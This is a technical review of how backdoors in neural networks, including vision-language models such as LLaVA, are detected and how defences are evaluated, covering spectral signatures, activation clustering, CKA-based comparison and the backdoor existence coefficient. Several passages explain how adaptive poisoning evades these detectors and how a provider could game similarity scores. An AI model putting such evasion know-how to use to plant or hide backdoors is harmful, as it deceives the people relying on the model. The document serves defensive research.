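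Most of the failures on the left occur because k-means works poorly on clusters of very unequal size. The method that Guo and colleagues propose reached an AUC of 0.949 at a share of 2.5%. It looks for dense regions of any size and tests each one. To test a cluster, the defender takes its average offset from clean images of the same class and adds it to the features of clean images from other classes. If the model then assigns most of these to the suspect class, the cluster is poisoned. The offset is similar to the shift that Iwahana and colleagues compute, but it comes from the training images themselves.

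### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, score each image without forming clusters. For every class, the defender averages the feature vectors, subtracts the average from each one, and finds the direction v in which the centred features vary most (the top singular vector). The score of image x is

s(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²,

where R(x) is its feature vector and R̄ the class average. The defender removes the images with the highest scores and retrains. The projection is necessary because the plain lengths of clean and poisoned feature vectors overlap substantially.

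The score works only if v points from the clean images towards the poisoned ones. Suppose that clean images have a standard deviation of σ in that direction, and that a share e of the class is poisoned and lies a distance d further along. The class average moves by ed. The clean images are now centred at −ed and the poisoned ones at (1 − e)d, so the total variance in this direction is

σ² + (1 − e)(ed)² + e((1 − e)d)² = σ² + e(1 − e)d².

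With a shift of four standard deviations, the added variance is 0.76σ² at 5% poisoning and only 0.08σ² at 0.5%. In both cases, a line halfway between the clean and poisoned groups would misplace about 2% of each. But v is the direction of greatest variance, and ships also vary in ways unrelated to the poison, such as the difference between a yacht and a container ship. If the class has a variance of 2σ² in one of those directions, v will point that way and unusual ships will get the highest scores. For v to point towards the poison instead, the shift would have to exceed 4.6σ at 5% poisoning and 14σ at 0.5%.

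Even when the clean features vary equally in every direction, sampling noise limits what the top singular vector can detect. By a standard result on large random matrices, it picks up a hidden direction only if the added variance in that direction exceeds about √(p/n) times σ², where p is the number of features, n is the number of images and σ² is the clean variance in each direction. For 5,000 images, the threshold is 0.32σ² with 512 features and 0.11σ² with 64, so an added variance of 0.76σ² exceeds both thresholds and 0.08σ² exceeds neither.

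When half the class is poisoned, the clean and poisoned images both lie d/2 from the average and get the same scores. When more than half is poisoned, the clean images score higher.

The relevant figure is the proportion of the target class that is poisoned. In Qi and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 tests, 150 poisoned images made up 0.3% of the training set but, for a dirty-label attack, about 3% of the target class. Attackers can often succeed while poisoning only a small share of the data. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies the method to models of source code, reports attacks with an ASR of 100% at a poisoning rate of 1%.

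A later defence, SPECTRE, estimates how clean features vary and rescales the features accordingly, so that poisoned images stand out more. Both methods also need an estimate of how many images are poisoned, which a real defender may not have.

### The layer where the groups lie furthest apart

Defences based on separability usually use features from the penultimate layer. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, tested whether that layer best separates clean and triggered inputs. They ran six attacks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, using both ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 on each dataset. At every layer, they averaged the features of some clean images from the target class. They then measured the cosine similarity between this average and the features of each clean or triggered image that the model assigned to that class. Cosine similarity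 is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

In the second half of the network, the clean images begin to approach the class average before the triggered ones do. The gap between the groups widens until the layer where the trigger takes effect, then narrows as the triggered images also approach the average. With the BadNets attack on MobileNetV2 and the GTSRB dataset, the two groups had become similar by the last feature layer, so an investigator who looked only there would conclude that the model represents them alike.

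Jebreel and colleagues also found that clean images are enough to locate the widest gap. Except for WaNet on GTSRB with MobileNetV2, the gap is usually widest in the layer where clean images' similarity to their class average rises most, or in one of the two layers before it. Their detector adds up an incoming image's similarities over those three layers and flags the image if the sum is more than 2.5 standard deviations below the clean mean. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it caught 98.1% of triggered images on average and wrongly flagged 1.3% of clean ones, while activation clustering caught 96.9% and wrongly flagged 31.8%. On GTSRB with MobileNetV2, the detector caught all triggered images and wrongly flagged 5.9% of clean ones, while activation clustering caught 24.7% and wrongly flagged 12.3%.

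Those averages compare whole methods, so they don't isolate the effect of the layer. Jebreel and colleagues isolated it in a separate test, for BadNets on GTSRB, by changing only the features that three detectors used.

| Triggered images caught | Last feature layer | Selected layers |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 0.3% | 96.3% |
| SCAn, a statistical test of variation within classes | 46.1% | 86.2% |
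| Detector of Jebreel and colleagues | 1.3% | 99.99% |

False alarms barely changed, so the gain isn't the result of a looser threshold. The best layer can also be narrow. For WaNet on CIFAR-10, a single-layer version of their detector caught 98.1% at layer 8, 59.8% at layer 9 and nothing at layer 10. (Layer 10 appears to be the final classifier, where both groups have already received the same answer.)

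Guo and colleagues found the choice of layer much less important. They were responding to an earlier layer study that reduced the features with PCA, which keeps the few directions of greatest variance. When they instead used UMAP, which is designed to preserve each point's neighbourhood, clean and poisoned images separated well in every layer, and their defence worked about equally well on all of them. A layer can therefore contain a difference that PCA doesn't show. This doesn't fully explain the result of Jebreel and colleagues, whose detector used the full feature vectors and still failed at the last feature layer. But cosine similarity to one average is also a narrow measure, and a failure to separate the groups with one measure doesn't rule out separating them with another.

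### Plots of a defended model

Researchers often plot features before and after a defence to show that it worked. They usually use t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points on a plane. For each image, t-SNE converts the distances to other images into probabilities that favour near neighbours. It then moves the points until the probabilities on the plane match the originals as closely as possible.

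*Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) uses such plots for its defence, FT-SAM. At each step of fine-tuning, FT-SAM first changes the weights in the direction that most increases the error on clean images, changing larger weights more. It then updates the model using the gradient at the changed weights. This is meant to disturb neurons with large weights, which tend to have high TAC. The paper's example is a CIFAR-10 model with a Blended backdoor, whose trigger is a faint second image over the whole photograph.

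| | ASR | Triggered images in the t-SNE plot |
|---|---|---|
| Trojaned model | 97.7% | – |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 82.2% | Still in one cluster |
| After FT-SAM | 4.9% | Dispersed, close to clean images |

The plots agree with the success rates but, like NSR after a defence, they partly measure the same outcome again, because triggered images can hardly stay in one cluster once the model returns them to nine different classes. The plots would be more informative if they could show a response to the trigger that no longer changes the prediction, but t-SNE is poorly suited to showing that.

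Consider a layer of 512 features that vary equally and independently, where the trigger still shifts every image by four standard deviations in one direction. Two clean images of the same class lie about √(2 × 512) = 32 standard deviations apart. A clean image and a triggered one lie about √(1,024 + 16) = 32.2 apart, less than 1% further. Since t-SNE works from these distances, it would mix the two groups, although projecting the features onto the direction of the shift would separate them almost completely. Real features vary mostly along fewer directions, so the mixing would be weaker, but a model whose plot looks clean could still respond to the trigger in this way.

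The opposite error is also possible. The method adjusts the neighbourhood width to the local density, so gaps and cluster sizes on the plane have no fixed relation to distances in the layer. Other settings or another random start can give a different picture, and the plots of two models come from separate runs. Besides the plots, Zhu and colleagues report attribution maps, weight changes and success rates for ten attacks.

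### Measuring separation in the original space

Several measures avoid the projection onto a plane. The silhouette score compares an image's average distance to its own group, a, with its average distance to the other group, b:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b).

The silhouette score, averaged over all images, is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 for groups that overlap. In high dimensions, it has the same weakness as t-SNE. For the layer of 512 features just described, the score would be about 0.01 despite the four-standard-deviation shift.

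| Measure | Calculation | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette score | Compares distances within and between groups | Many irrelevant features hide a shift in a few |
| Standardised gap | Divides the distance between the group averages by the spread along the line joining them | Misses groups that differ in shape but not in average |
| Linear classifier | Learns to tell the groups apart on some images and predicts the rest | Needs enough images; accuracy on its own training images is misleading |
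| Distance between pairs | Compares each triggered image with its clean original | Needs the trigger |

The right comparison group changes after a defence. In a trojaned model, the investigator checks whether triggered images differ from clean images of the target class. In a defended model, separation from the target class can be a sign of success. If the target class is ships, for example, a triggered dog that the model classifies correctly should lie far from them. The investigator should therefore compare triggered dogs with clean dogs, or each triggered image with its clean original. The clean model again serves as the control. Researchers use measures such as CKA for the separate problem of comparing the positions of images across two models.

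### Is separability a general property of backdoors?

To test how far separability holds, Qi and colleagues trained ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 with six existing attacks and two adaptive attacks of their own, designed to reduce separation by changing only the training data. They calculated the silhouette score between the clean and poisoned training images in the target class, and recorded how much of the poison each defence caught.

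| | Silhouette | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.47 | 98.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Input-aware attack | 0.44 | 87.8% | 30.6% | 99.8% |
| Clean-label attack | 0.40 | 94.4% | 33.3% | 100% |
| ISSBA (a different trigger for each image) | 0.39 | 63.5% | 0% | 100% |
| TaCT (works on one source class) | 0.29 | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100% |
| Blended | 0.26 | 53.8% | 0% | 96.4% |
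| Adaptive-Blend | 0.11 | 13.3% | 0% | 6.9% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 0.09 | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |

For the six existing attacks, clean and triggered inputs were separable, and SPECTRE separated them. Where activation clustering failed on these attacks, it was probably because the share of poisoned images was small. When the number of poisoned images increased from 150 to 300, activation clustering's catch rate rose from 0% to 85.3% for Blended and from 33.3% to 100% for the clean-label attack, but stayed at 0% for ISSBA. The figures near 33% are averages of three runs, and probably mean that the method caught all the poisoned images in one run and none in the other two.

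All four defences that Qi and colleagues tried, including SCAn, missed most of the poison in the adaptive attacks, however. Spectral signatures removed 225 images from every class, but did only a little better than picking that many at random from the target class, which would catch about 4% of the poison. The attacks still worked, with an ASR of 76.5% for Adaptive-Blend and 97.5% for Adaptive-Patch. A backdoor can therefore succeed without the strong separation that these defences need.

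That conclusion is narrower than saying the groups are indistinguishable. ResNet-20 has 64 features in this layer. If they varied equally, a shift of four standard deviations would give a silhouette of only 0.06, lower than either adaptive attack's score. Qi and colleagues found that a linear boundary, drawn with knowledge of which images were poisoned, still showed some difference between the groups. They appear to have drawn the boundary and measured the distances on the same images, which exaggerates separation. A test on held-out images would show how much separation remains.

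Detection also depends on the network. On CIFAR-10, spectral signatures caught 59.3% of the Adaptive-Blend poison and 53.3% of the Adaptive-Patch poison with VGG-16, but 3.3% and 2.7% with MobileNet-V2. The adaptive attacks also became much easier to detect when Qi and colleagues raised the number of poisoned images to 1,000.

An attacker who controls training can make triggered inputs harder to detect by bringing their features close to those of the target class. Jebreel and colleagues tested their layer-wise detector against a BadNets model trained this way. At the strongest setting that kept clean accuracy above 90%, the detection rate fell from 99.5% to 26.2% for activation clustering and from 96.6% to zero for SCAn, while the layer-wise detector still caught 94.2% of triggered inputs. A slightly stronger setting reduced the layer-wise detector's rate to 24.2%, but also lowered clean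 accuracy to 80%.

Weak separation can occur without any such effort. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the example of a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, where clean and poisoned features do not separate well. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examines patterns that act as triggers in models that nobody has poisoned. In these models, activation clustering gave similar silhouette scores to sets of clean images and sets that included triggered ones, and many of the clean sets scored high. The similar scores fit the explanations of why clusters form, since a model that never saw the trigger in training had no reason to learn a special response to it. Clean sets may also score high in poisoned models, because ordinary variety within a class can look like a second cluster.

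*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that every defence needs such assumptions, because finding poisoned images is not a well-defined task without assumptions. On that view, latent separability is a useful assumption that covers many attacks, though an informed attacker can break it. An investigator who has the trigger can measure the separation directly. The measurement should use triggered test images, because the scores in the table describe poisoned training images, which may lie elsewhere in feature space.

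## Comparing the feature spaces of two models

A silhouette score or a t-SNE plot describes one model at a time. Checking whether a defence has made a trojaned model resemble a clean one requires comparing features across two networks. Pang and colleagues did not define the measure for this comparison. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA), which has become one of the most widely used measures.

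### Why neurons don't line up

Neuron 8 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 8 in another. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. Which neuron ends up with which role depends on the random starting weights, so two networks trained on the same photographs from different starting weights will have their features in a different order.

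Renumbering the neurons wouldn't solve the problem, because one network may respond to ships' hulls with a single neuron while another spreads the response over five neurons that also respond to other things. Wang and others (2018), whom Kornblith and colleagues cite, looked for groups of neurons in two networks that could reproduce each other through weighted sums. They found only very small groups in the intermediate layers.

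The difficulty mainly affects comparisons with a separately trained clean model. A defended model starts from the trojaned model's weights, so most of its neurons probably keep their roles. An investigator can therefore reasonably compare TAC neuron by neuron.

### How CKA works

CKA compares how two layers represent the same images. The investigator runs n images through both models and writes each layer's activations as a matrix, X for one model and Y for the other, with one row per image and one column per neuron. The two matrices can have different numbers of columns. The investigator subtracts each column's average, then calculates XXᵀ, an n-by-n table of the dot products between every pair of rows. A large positive entry means the layer responds similarly to the two images. YYᵀ is the same kind of table for the other model, with the images in the same order.

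Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two tables, treated as long lists of numbers. A matrix identity gives the same result without building the tables:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where the double bars are Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). Only the numerator has a square. Some papers misprint the formula with squared norms in the denominator too, and a layer compared with itself would then generally not score 1.

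Rotating or reflecting one layer's feature space doesn't change CKA, and neither does multiplying all of its activations by the same number. The order of the neurons doesn't matter either, because reordering them is a special case of rotation and reflection. Stretching some directions more than others does change CKA. *POUR* (2025), a paper on making models forget selected data, proves that a slight uneven stretch changes it only slightly.

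Kornblith and colleagues argue against measures that also ignore uneven stretching. They prove that any measure unaffected by every invertible linear transformation gives the same score to all layers with at least as many neurons as there are images, as long as the images' activations are linearly independent. Convolutional layers are often that wide. They also found that separately trained networks develop similar high-variance directions, so the relative variance of directions is useful information.

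Their main test used ten convolutional networks with the same ten-layer design, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer of another, which should be the one in the same position. CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and between 1.4% and 15.1% for several versions of canonical correlation analysis. The contrast was much weaker on transformers, where all the measures did reasonably well. The test shows that CKA can detect features that two ordinary networks share, which is necessary for finding a backdoor but far from sufficient.

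### A worked example with four inputs

Take four inputs: a plain dog, a plain ship, a dog with the white square and a ship with the white square. A class feature u distinguishes dogs from ships, and a trigger feature v responds to the square:

u = (−1, 1, −1, 1)
v = (−1, −1, 1, 1)

The clean model has only u, the trojaned model has u and v, and the defended model has u and half of v. Each feature already has a mean of zero. The pairwise dot products are as follows.

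| Pair of inputs | Clean model | Trojaned model | Defended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An input with itself | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Same class, only one with the trigger | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Different classes, both or neither with the trigger | −1 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Different classes, only one with the trigger | −1 | −2 | −1.25 |

In the clean model, the dog image with the square is as similar to the plain dog image as the plain image is to itself, but in the trojaned model the similarity between the two images is 0.

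To compare the trojaned model with the clean one, note that u · u and v · v are both 4, while u · v is 0. The numerator of CKA is therefore 4² = 16. The norm is √(4² + 4²) = 5.66 for the trojaned model and 4 for the clean model, so

CKA(trojaned, clean) = 16 / (5.66 × 4) = 0.71.

For the defended model, the numerator is 4² + 2² = 20 and the norm is √(4² + 1²) = 4.12, so

CKA(trojaned, defended) = 20 / (5.66 × 4.12) = 0.86.

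The defended model is closer to the trojaned model than the clean model is, which correctly suggests that part of the backdoor remains. But the CKA between the defended and clean models is 0.97, and an investigator who calculated only that number might conclude that the defence had nearly succeeded. The score is so high because halving v quarters its variance, and CKA then multiplies variances together. If a fraction a of the trigger feature remained, the CKA with the clean model would be 1/√(1 + a⁴), which quickly approaches 1 as a falls.

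None of the three numbers measures whether the trigger still works. If the final classifier gave v twice as much weight as before, the defended model would produce exactly the same outputs as the trojaned one. The backdoor existence coefficient uses comparisons of this kind to score how much of the backdoor remains.

### The choice of probe inputs

If we remove the two triggered inputs from the example, v is −1 for both remaining inputs, and subtracting the average turns it into 0. The trojaned and clean models then have identical features and a CKA of 1. Using only the triggered inputs also gives 1, because v is constant there too. Two inputs are too few for a real test, because any two layers that distinguish them will score 1, but a thousand clean images would give the same result if v were the only difference between the models.

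The probe set therefore needs both kinds of input, and the proportion matters. If a share p of the images have the trigger, with dogs and ships equally common in both groups, the CKA of the trojaned and clean models is

1/√(1 + (4p(1 − p))²).

The similarity is 0.71 when half the images have the trigger, 0.94 when a tenth do, and 0.999 when one in a hundred does, although the models are the same in all three cases. Using each image once with the trigger and once without gives p = ½, which maximises the trigger feature's variance.

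The number of images also affects CKA. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that CKA rises towards 1 as the number of features grows relative to the number of inputs, even if the two layers are random and unrelated. For two layers of p independent, normally distributed features and n images, the expected score is roughly p/(p + n). With 512 features, this is 0.84 for 100 images, 0.34 for 1,000 and 0.05 for 10,000. Real features vary mostly along a few directions, so the bias is smaller, but it could still make a defended model look clean when the probe set is small. A debiased version of CKA corrects for this and ranges from −1 to 1.

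*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) measured how stable similarity scores are by recalculating them on 500 random subsets of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Linear CKA was stable with ten images per class. A version of CKA that emphasises close neighbours still varied slightly more with thirty images per class, because it depends more on the details of particular images.

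The choice of images can also have odd effects. *ContraSim* (2023) used CKA to match images with captions across pairs of vision and language models. In three of four pairs, CKA did better when the candidates resembled one another than when they were random, even though similar candidates should be harder to match. The paper's own measure, also called ContraSim, is trained on examples. It matched 98.7% correctly for one pair of larger models, compared with 45.6% for CKA. However, a trained measure needs suitable training pairs, and one trained on clean images might learn to ignore a trigger.

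### Canonical correlation and Procrustes distance

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for weighted sums of neurons in one layer that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums in the other. It ignores rotation, and it also ignores how much each direction varies. Procrustes distance keeps the sizes. It scales both matrices to length 1, rotates one to fit the other as closely as possible, and measures the distance that remains. The distance is √(2 − 2s), where

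s = (sum of the singular values of YᵀX) / (‖X‖ · ‖Y‖).

If we summarise CCA by its average squared correlation and Procrustes by s, 1 is a perfect match for all three measures. The four-input example gives these results.

| | Trojaned and clean | Trojaned and defended | Clean and defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| CCA | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Procrustes | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

CCA shows no difference between any of the models, because all of them contain u and this summary counts only as many directions as the smaller layer has. The defended model is closer to the clean one under CKA but closer to the trojaned one under Procrustes, so an investigator could reach opposite conclusions about whether the defence had worked from two reasonable measures. Halving v halves its contribution to s, but CKA uses variances and so gives the remainder much less weight.

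Ding, Denain and Steinhardt point out in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that the common measures also disagree on real networks, often on questions as basic as whether networks that differ only in their random initialisation learn similar representations. In their survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) recommend choosing a measure according to the purpose. They describe CKA as the usual choice for comparing across architectures and CCA as useful for closely related spaces. For local structure they suggest mutual nearest neighbours, which checks whether two points are each among the other's nearest. By that reasoning, CCA would suit a trojaned model and its defended version, but the example shows that it can miss a trigger feature that has shrunk without disappearing.

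### The case against CKA

Davari and others (2022) raised the best-known objections to CKA. According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, they showed that moving a subset of the inputs in feature space can change CKA a great deal, and that someone can deliberately raise or lower the score without changing what the network does.

Extending the four-input example shows how a few outlying inputs can affect CKA. With one triggered image in a hundred, the CKA of the trojaned and clean models was 0.999. If the trojaned model moved its triggered images ten times as far, the score would fall to 0.24, although the other 99% of images would still have exactly the same arrangement in both models. A trigger tends to move a few inputs a long way, so this sensitivity is partly what makes CKA useful for studying backdoors. However, a handful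 of corrupted photographs could lower the score in the same way, so a low CKA on a mixed set of images is hard to interpret until the investigator has checked which images are responsible.

High-variance directions cause the opposite problem. CKA weights each pair of directions by the product of their variances, so the directions with the most variance dominate. In the penultimate layer of two CIFAR-10 networks, Kornblith and colleagues found that the shared part of the feature space had about ten dimensions, roughly the number of classes. Suppose a layer has nine equally strong class directions instead of the single u, plus a trigger direction of the same strength. Even with the trigger on half the images, the CKA of the trojaned and clean models is √(9/10) = 0.95, compared with 0.71 before. If a defence halved the trigger feature, the defended model would have a CKA of 0.997 with the clean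 one. Differences between separately trained clean models could easily hide a gap that small.

A simple rescaling can also change the score without changing the network's behaviour. Doubling the output of the neuron that carries v in the penultimate layer and halving its weights in the final classifier leaves the network's outputs identical for every input, yet the CKA between the original and the altered model is 0.86. The defended model has the same score, so a CKA of 0.86 could mean that the trigger feature has lost half its strength or that the network's behaviour has not changed.

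Defenders of CKA can answer some of these objections. Kornblith and colleagues would say that the sizes of directions are fairly consistent between trained networks, so arbitrary rescaling is unlikely to happen by accident. *POUR* adds that similarities between pairs of images vary much less between training runs than the activations of individual neurons, and that small distortions have small effects. Debiasing deals with the drift on small probe sets. These are decent reasons to trust CKA for ordinary training runs, but not when an attacker includes the score in the training objective.

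Comparisons between architectures need extra care. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) warns that CKA can underestimate the similarity of layers of different types, such as convolutional and deconvolutional ones, so it compares two scores only when both involve the same combination of layer types. CKA is insensitive to rotation, but this doesn't remove the problem because two architectures can differ in many other ways.

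### Cross-examining two providers' models

A defender without the trigger cannot build the mixed probe set, but can instead search for a trigger that makes two models disagree. In *Lie Detector*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) imagine a customer who pays two independent providers to train a model for the same task. Either provider may have planted a backdoor. The customer has clean data but no model known to be clean.

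The search adjusts a mask, which selects the pixels to change, and a pattern, which supplies their new values. Using about 1,000 clean images, it looks for a small change that produces the attacker's output in a model and lowers the CKA between the two models in a late layer. (The printed formula minimises a total that includes 1 − CKA, which would make the models more alike unless that term has a negative weight. The accompanying text describes the opposite aim.)

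The customer then fine-tunes both models on a tenth of the clean data and tests the reconstructed trigger again. If its success rate has fallen by more than 20 percentage points, the model counts as backdoored. This step is meant to separate planted triggers from adversarial patterns, which can also fool clean models.

Wang and colleagues calculate CKA on triggered images only. In the four-input example, this gave a score of 1 because subtracting the average removed the trigger's constant effect. Their method can still work because a real backdoor does more than add a constant. It moves the features of triggered dog, cat and lorry images towards those of the target class, so the three classes differ less in the trojaned model than in the clean one. CKA falls because the trojaned model has lost some of the arrangement of the classes.

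Their measurements for each layer fit this account. Between the first and fourth blocks, CKA fell from 0.97 to 0.87 for clean ResNet-18 models and from 0.95 to 0.43 for backdoored ones. The clean models provide the needed control, but there is only one value for each layer and no measure of spread.

They tested the whole method on image classifiers, on CLIP, which matches images with text, and on LLaVA, which writes text about images.

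| Model and data | Attacks per dataset | Backdoored models detected | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 3 | 100% | 0% |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 3 | 97.5–100% | 0–5% |
| CLIP, Caltech101 and ImageNet | 3 | 90–100% | 0–5% |
| LLaVA, COCO and Flickr-30K | 2 | 90–95% | 0–10% |

For each attack, Wang and colleagues used 20 clean and 20 backdoored ResNet-18 models, and ten of each for CLIP and LLaVA. A rate of 97.5% isn't possible with 20 models, so the figures are presumably averages over repeated runs. On ResNet-18, the best older detectors did nearly as well as their method. Their method's advantage was larger on LLaVA, where SEER, a detector designed for vision-language models, caught 80% to 85% of the backdoored models. Their table for the test across architectures lists detection rates of 90% for CLIP and LLaVA and 80% for MiniGPT-4, another vision-language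 model, although they write that the method reaches 100% detection with no false positives in that test.

These results depend partly on the fine-tuning step. Without it, the search detected just as many backdoored models but wrongly flagged 10% to 30% of the clean ones. Two clean models will disagree on some artificial patterns, and a search designed to find disagreement will tend to find those patterns. The choice of similarity measure also seems to matter, since detection got worse when Wang and colleagues replaced CKA with CCA or cosine similarity.

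The fine-tuning step works only if fine-tuning weakens backdoors. IMC and the latent backdoor each lost less than 20 points when Pang and colleagues retrained whole networks, so a model with either one would pass this test as clean. Lie Detector's experiments don't include either attack.

Wang and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't know how detection works. They say this keeps the method robust against adaptive attacks, but the assumption only excludes such attacks from consideration. CKA can easily change without any change in the model's behaviour, so a provider who knew about the test might be able to keep the score high on triggered images.

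### Comparing many clients in federated learning

In federated learning, many clients train copies of a shared model on their private data, and a server averages the results. One malicious client can plant a backdoor in the shared model. But the server can compare many models at once, most of which presumably come from honest clients.

*Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses a method closely related to CKA. The server runs 100 clean test inputs per class through each client's model and calculates the cosine distance between the output vectors for every pair of inputs, which gives one table of cosine distances per client. The distance between two clients is 1 minus the Pearson correlation of their tables.

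The server then calculates each client's local outlier factor, which compares how tightly the client's neighbours cluster with how close the client is to them. The factor is about 1 for a client inside the main group and higher for an isolated one. The server removes clients scoring above 1.5 and recalculates, because several malicious clients can make one another look less isolated. If the remaining clients still lie unusually far apart, the server lowers the threshold.

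Zhang and colleagues tested this on three image and two text datasets with ten clients, up to four of them malicious. They report F1 scores, which equal 1 for perfect detection and fall with missed attackers and false alarms. The average was 0.982 when all clients had similar data and 0.97 when their data differed. An older detector that examines changes in the weights averaged 0.63 and 0.57 in the same two settings. With four malicious clients, removing the flagged clients left an ASR of at most 2.6% on the image tasks and 4.9% on the text tasks.

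These backdoors also changed the model's behaviour on clean inputs, so this result is consistent with the four-input example, where clean inputs could not reveal the backdoor. On the two text datasets, the attacks visibly reduced clean accuracy. Averaging all the clients gave 49% and 26%, compared with 77% and 59% after removing the flagged clients. On the image datasets, clean accuracy barely fell, but the malicious clients trained for ten epochs in each round and the honest ones for five, and the extra training alone might make a client stand out. Testing honest clients that also train for ten epochs would show how much of the difference comes from the backdoor.

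The method also detected every malicious client in a stealthier attack that kept the weight changes close to those of honest clients. However, models with similar weights can still produce different outputs. An attacker could add the dissimilarity table to the training objective, since calculating it requires only clean images. Zhang and colleagues argue that a client close enough to the honest ones to escape detection could not plant an effective backdoor, but they don't test an attack that uses the table this way.

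### Translating between two face-recognition models

CKA gives one score for a whole set of images, but a defender who checks images as they arrive needs a score for each one. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues, 2024) obtains this score by translating one model's features into the other's. A face-recognition model turns a photograph into a vector called an embedding, and treats two photographs as showing the same person if their embeddings are close. In these experiments, a backdoor makes the model mistake one particular person, the impostor, for another, the victim, when the trigger is present.

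The translator is a single linear layer,

translated embedding = W · (embedding from model A) + c,

which Unnervik and colleagues train on unlabelled photographs of faces until the translated embeddings point in nearly the same direction as model B's embeddings of the same photographs. In use, both models process each new photograph. If the cosine similarity between the translated embedding and model B's is too low, the pair disagrees and the system flags the photograph.

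The experiments paired backdoored FaceNet models with clean FaceNets, with InsightFace (another face-recognition network) and with FaceNets that had a different backdoor. The table gives the share of triggered photographs that each pairing missed at thresholds that wrongly flag 1% and 5% of clean photographs. The ranges cover both directions of translation.

| Backdoored FaceNet paired with | Large trigger, 1% | Large trigger, 5% | Small trigger, 1% | Small trigger, 5% |
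|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean FaceNet | 0.6–1.5% | 0% | 11–13% | 4.2–4.4% |
| Clean InsightFace | 37–49% | 1.9–12.8% | 32–33% | 4.9–6.6% |
| FaceNet with a different backdoor | 31% | 2.0% | 12% | 3.6% |

At the 1% threshold, pairing two different architectures misses far more attacks than pairing a backdoored FaceNet with a clean one. This is presumably because a linear translation fits less well between different architectures, so the two models disagree more on ordinary inputs and the disagreement caused by a trigger is harder to detect.

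At the 5% threshold, pairs of clean models flagged 13% to 31% of the triggered photographs, so the much better results at that setting can't be credited entirely to the backdoor. The trigger covers part of the face, which alone can make two clean models disagree. At the 1% threshold, the clean pairs flagged at most 4.2%, so nearly all detections there must come from the backdoor. The small-trigger results also rest on only six models, because training often failed to plant the backdoor and Unnervik and colleagues kept only the models in which it worked.

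They expect more effective backdoors to be easier to catch, because the closer the trigger moves the impostor's embedding to the victim's, the further that embedding is from where the other model puts the impostor. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in both models, with the same trigger and the same two people. That is difficult if the models come from unrelated suppliers, but much easier if both suppliers train on the same public photo collection and the attacker has poisoned it.

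## Testing whether a defence removed the backdoor or only silenced it

A defence that brings the ASR close to zero has stopped the trigger from changing the model's answer, either by removing the backdoor or by only silencing it. After removal, the network responds to the white square as a clean network does, as a small change of pixels. A silenced backdoor leaves the network's special response to the square in place, but that response no longer determines the output. The difference matters most when someone trains the model further. When Iwahana and colleagues pruned networks backdoored with BadNets on GTSRB, fine-tuning on clean images brought the backdoor back, so pruning had evidently only silenced it.

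### The backdoor existence coefficient

*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) proposed the backdoor existence coefficient (BEC), a score for how much of a backdoor remains after a defence. Calculating it requires the trigger, the trojaned model from before the defence and a clean model, so it is a diagnostic for defences rather than a backdoor detector.

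The investigator first calculates the TAC of the neurons in each layer of the trojaned model and selects those with high values. From the defended and clean models, the investigator takes the neurons at the same positions. All three models then process the same triggered images, and CKA compares the selected neurons layer by layer. Write S_DA for the similarity between the defended and trojaned models in one layer, and S_CA for the similarity between the clean and trojaned models. The last step rescales each layer so that the clean model scores 0 and the trojaned model scores 1, and averages over the N layers:

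BEC = (1/N) Σ (S_DA − S_CA) / (1 − S_CA).

The four-input example has a single layer and hardly any neurons, so we can skip the selection and use all four inputs. The trojaned model had a CKA of 0.71 with the clean model and 0.86 with the defended one, which gives

BEC = (0.86 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.51

before rounding the CKA values. The defended model kept half of the trigger feature, so 0.51 looks like a direct reading of what is left, but that is a coincidence. A model that kept a quarter of the feature would score 0.15, and one that kept three quarters would score 0.87.

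Now suppose that the defence changes only the final classifier, so that the trigger feature v no longer counts towards any class. The ASR is 0, but the features are still those of the trojaned model, so S_DA is 1 in every layer and the BEC is 1. The defence has silenced the backdoor completely, and the ASR alone can't distinguish this from removing it.

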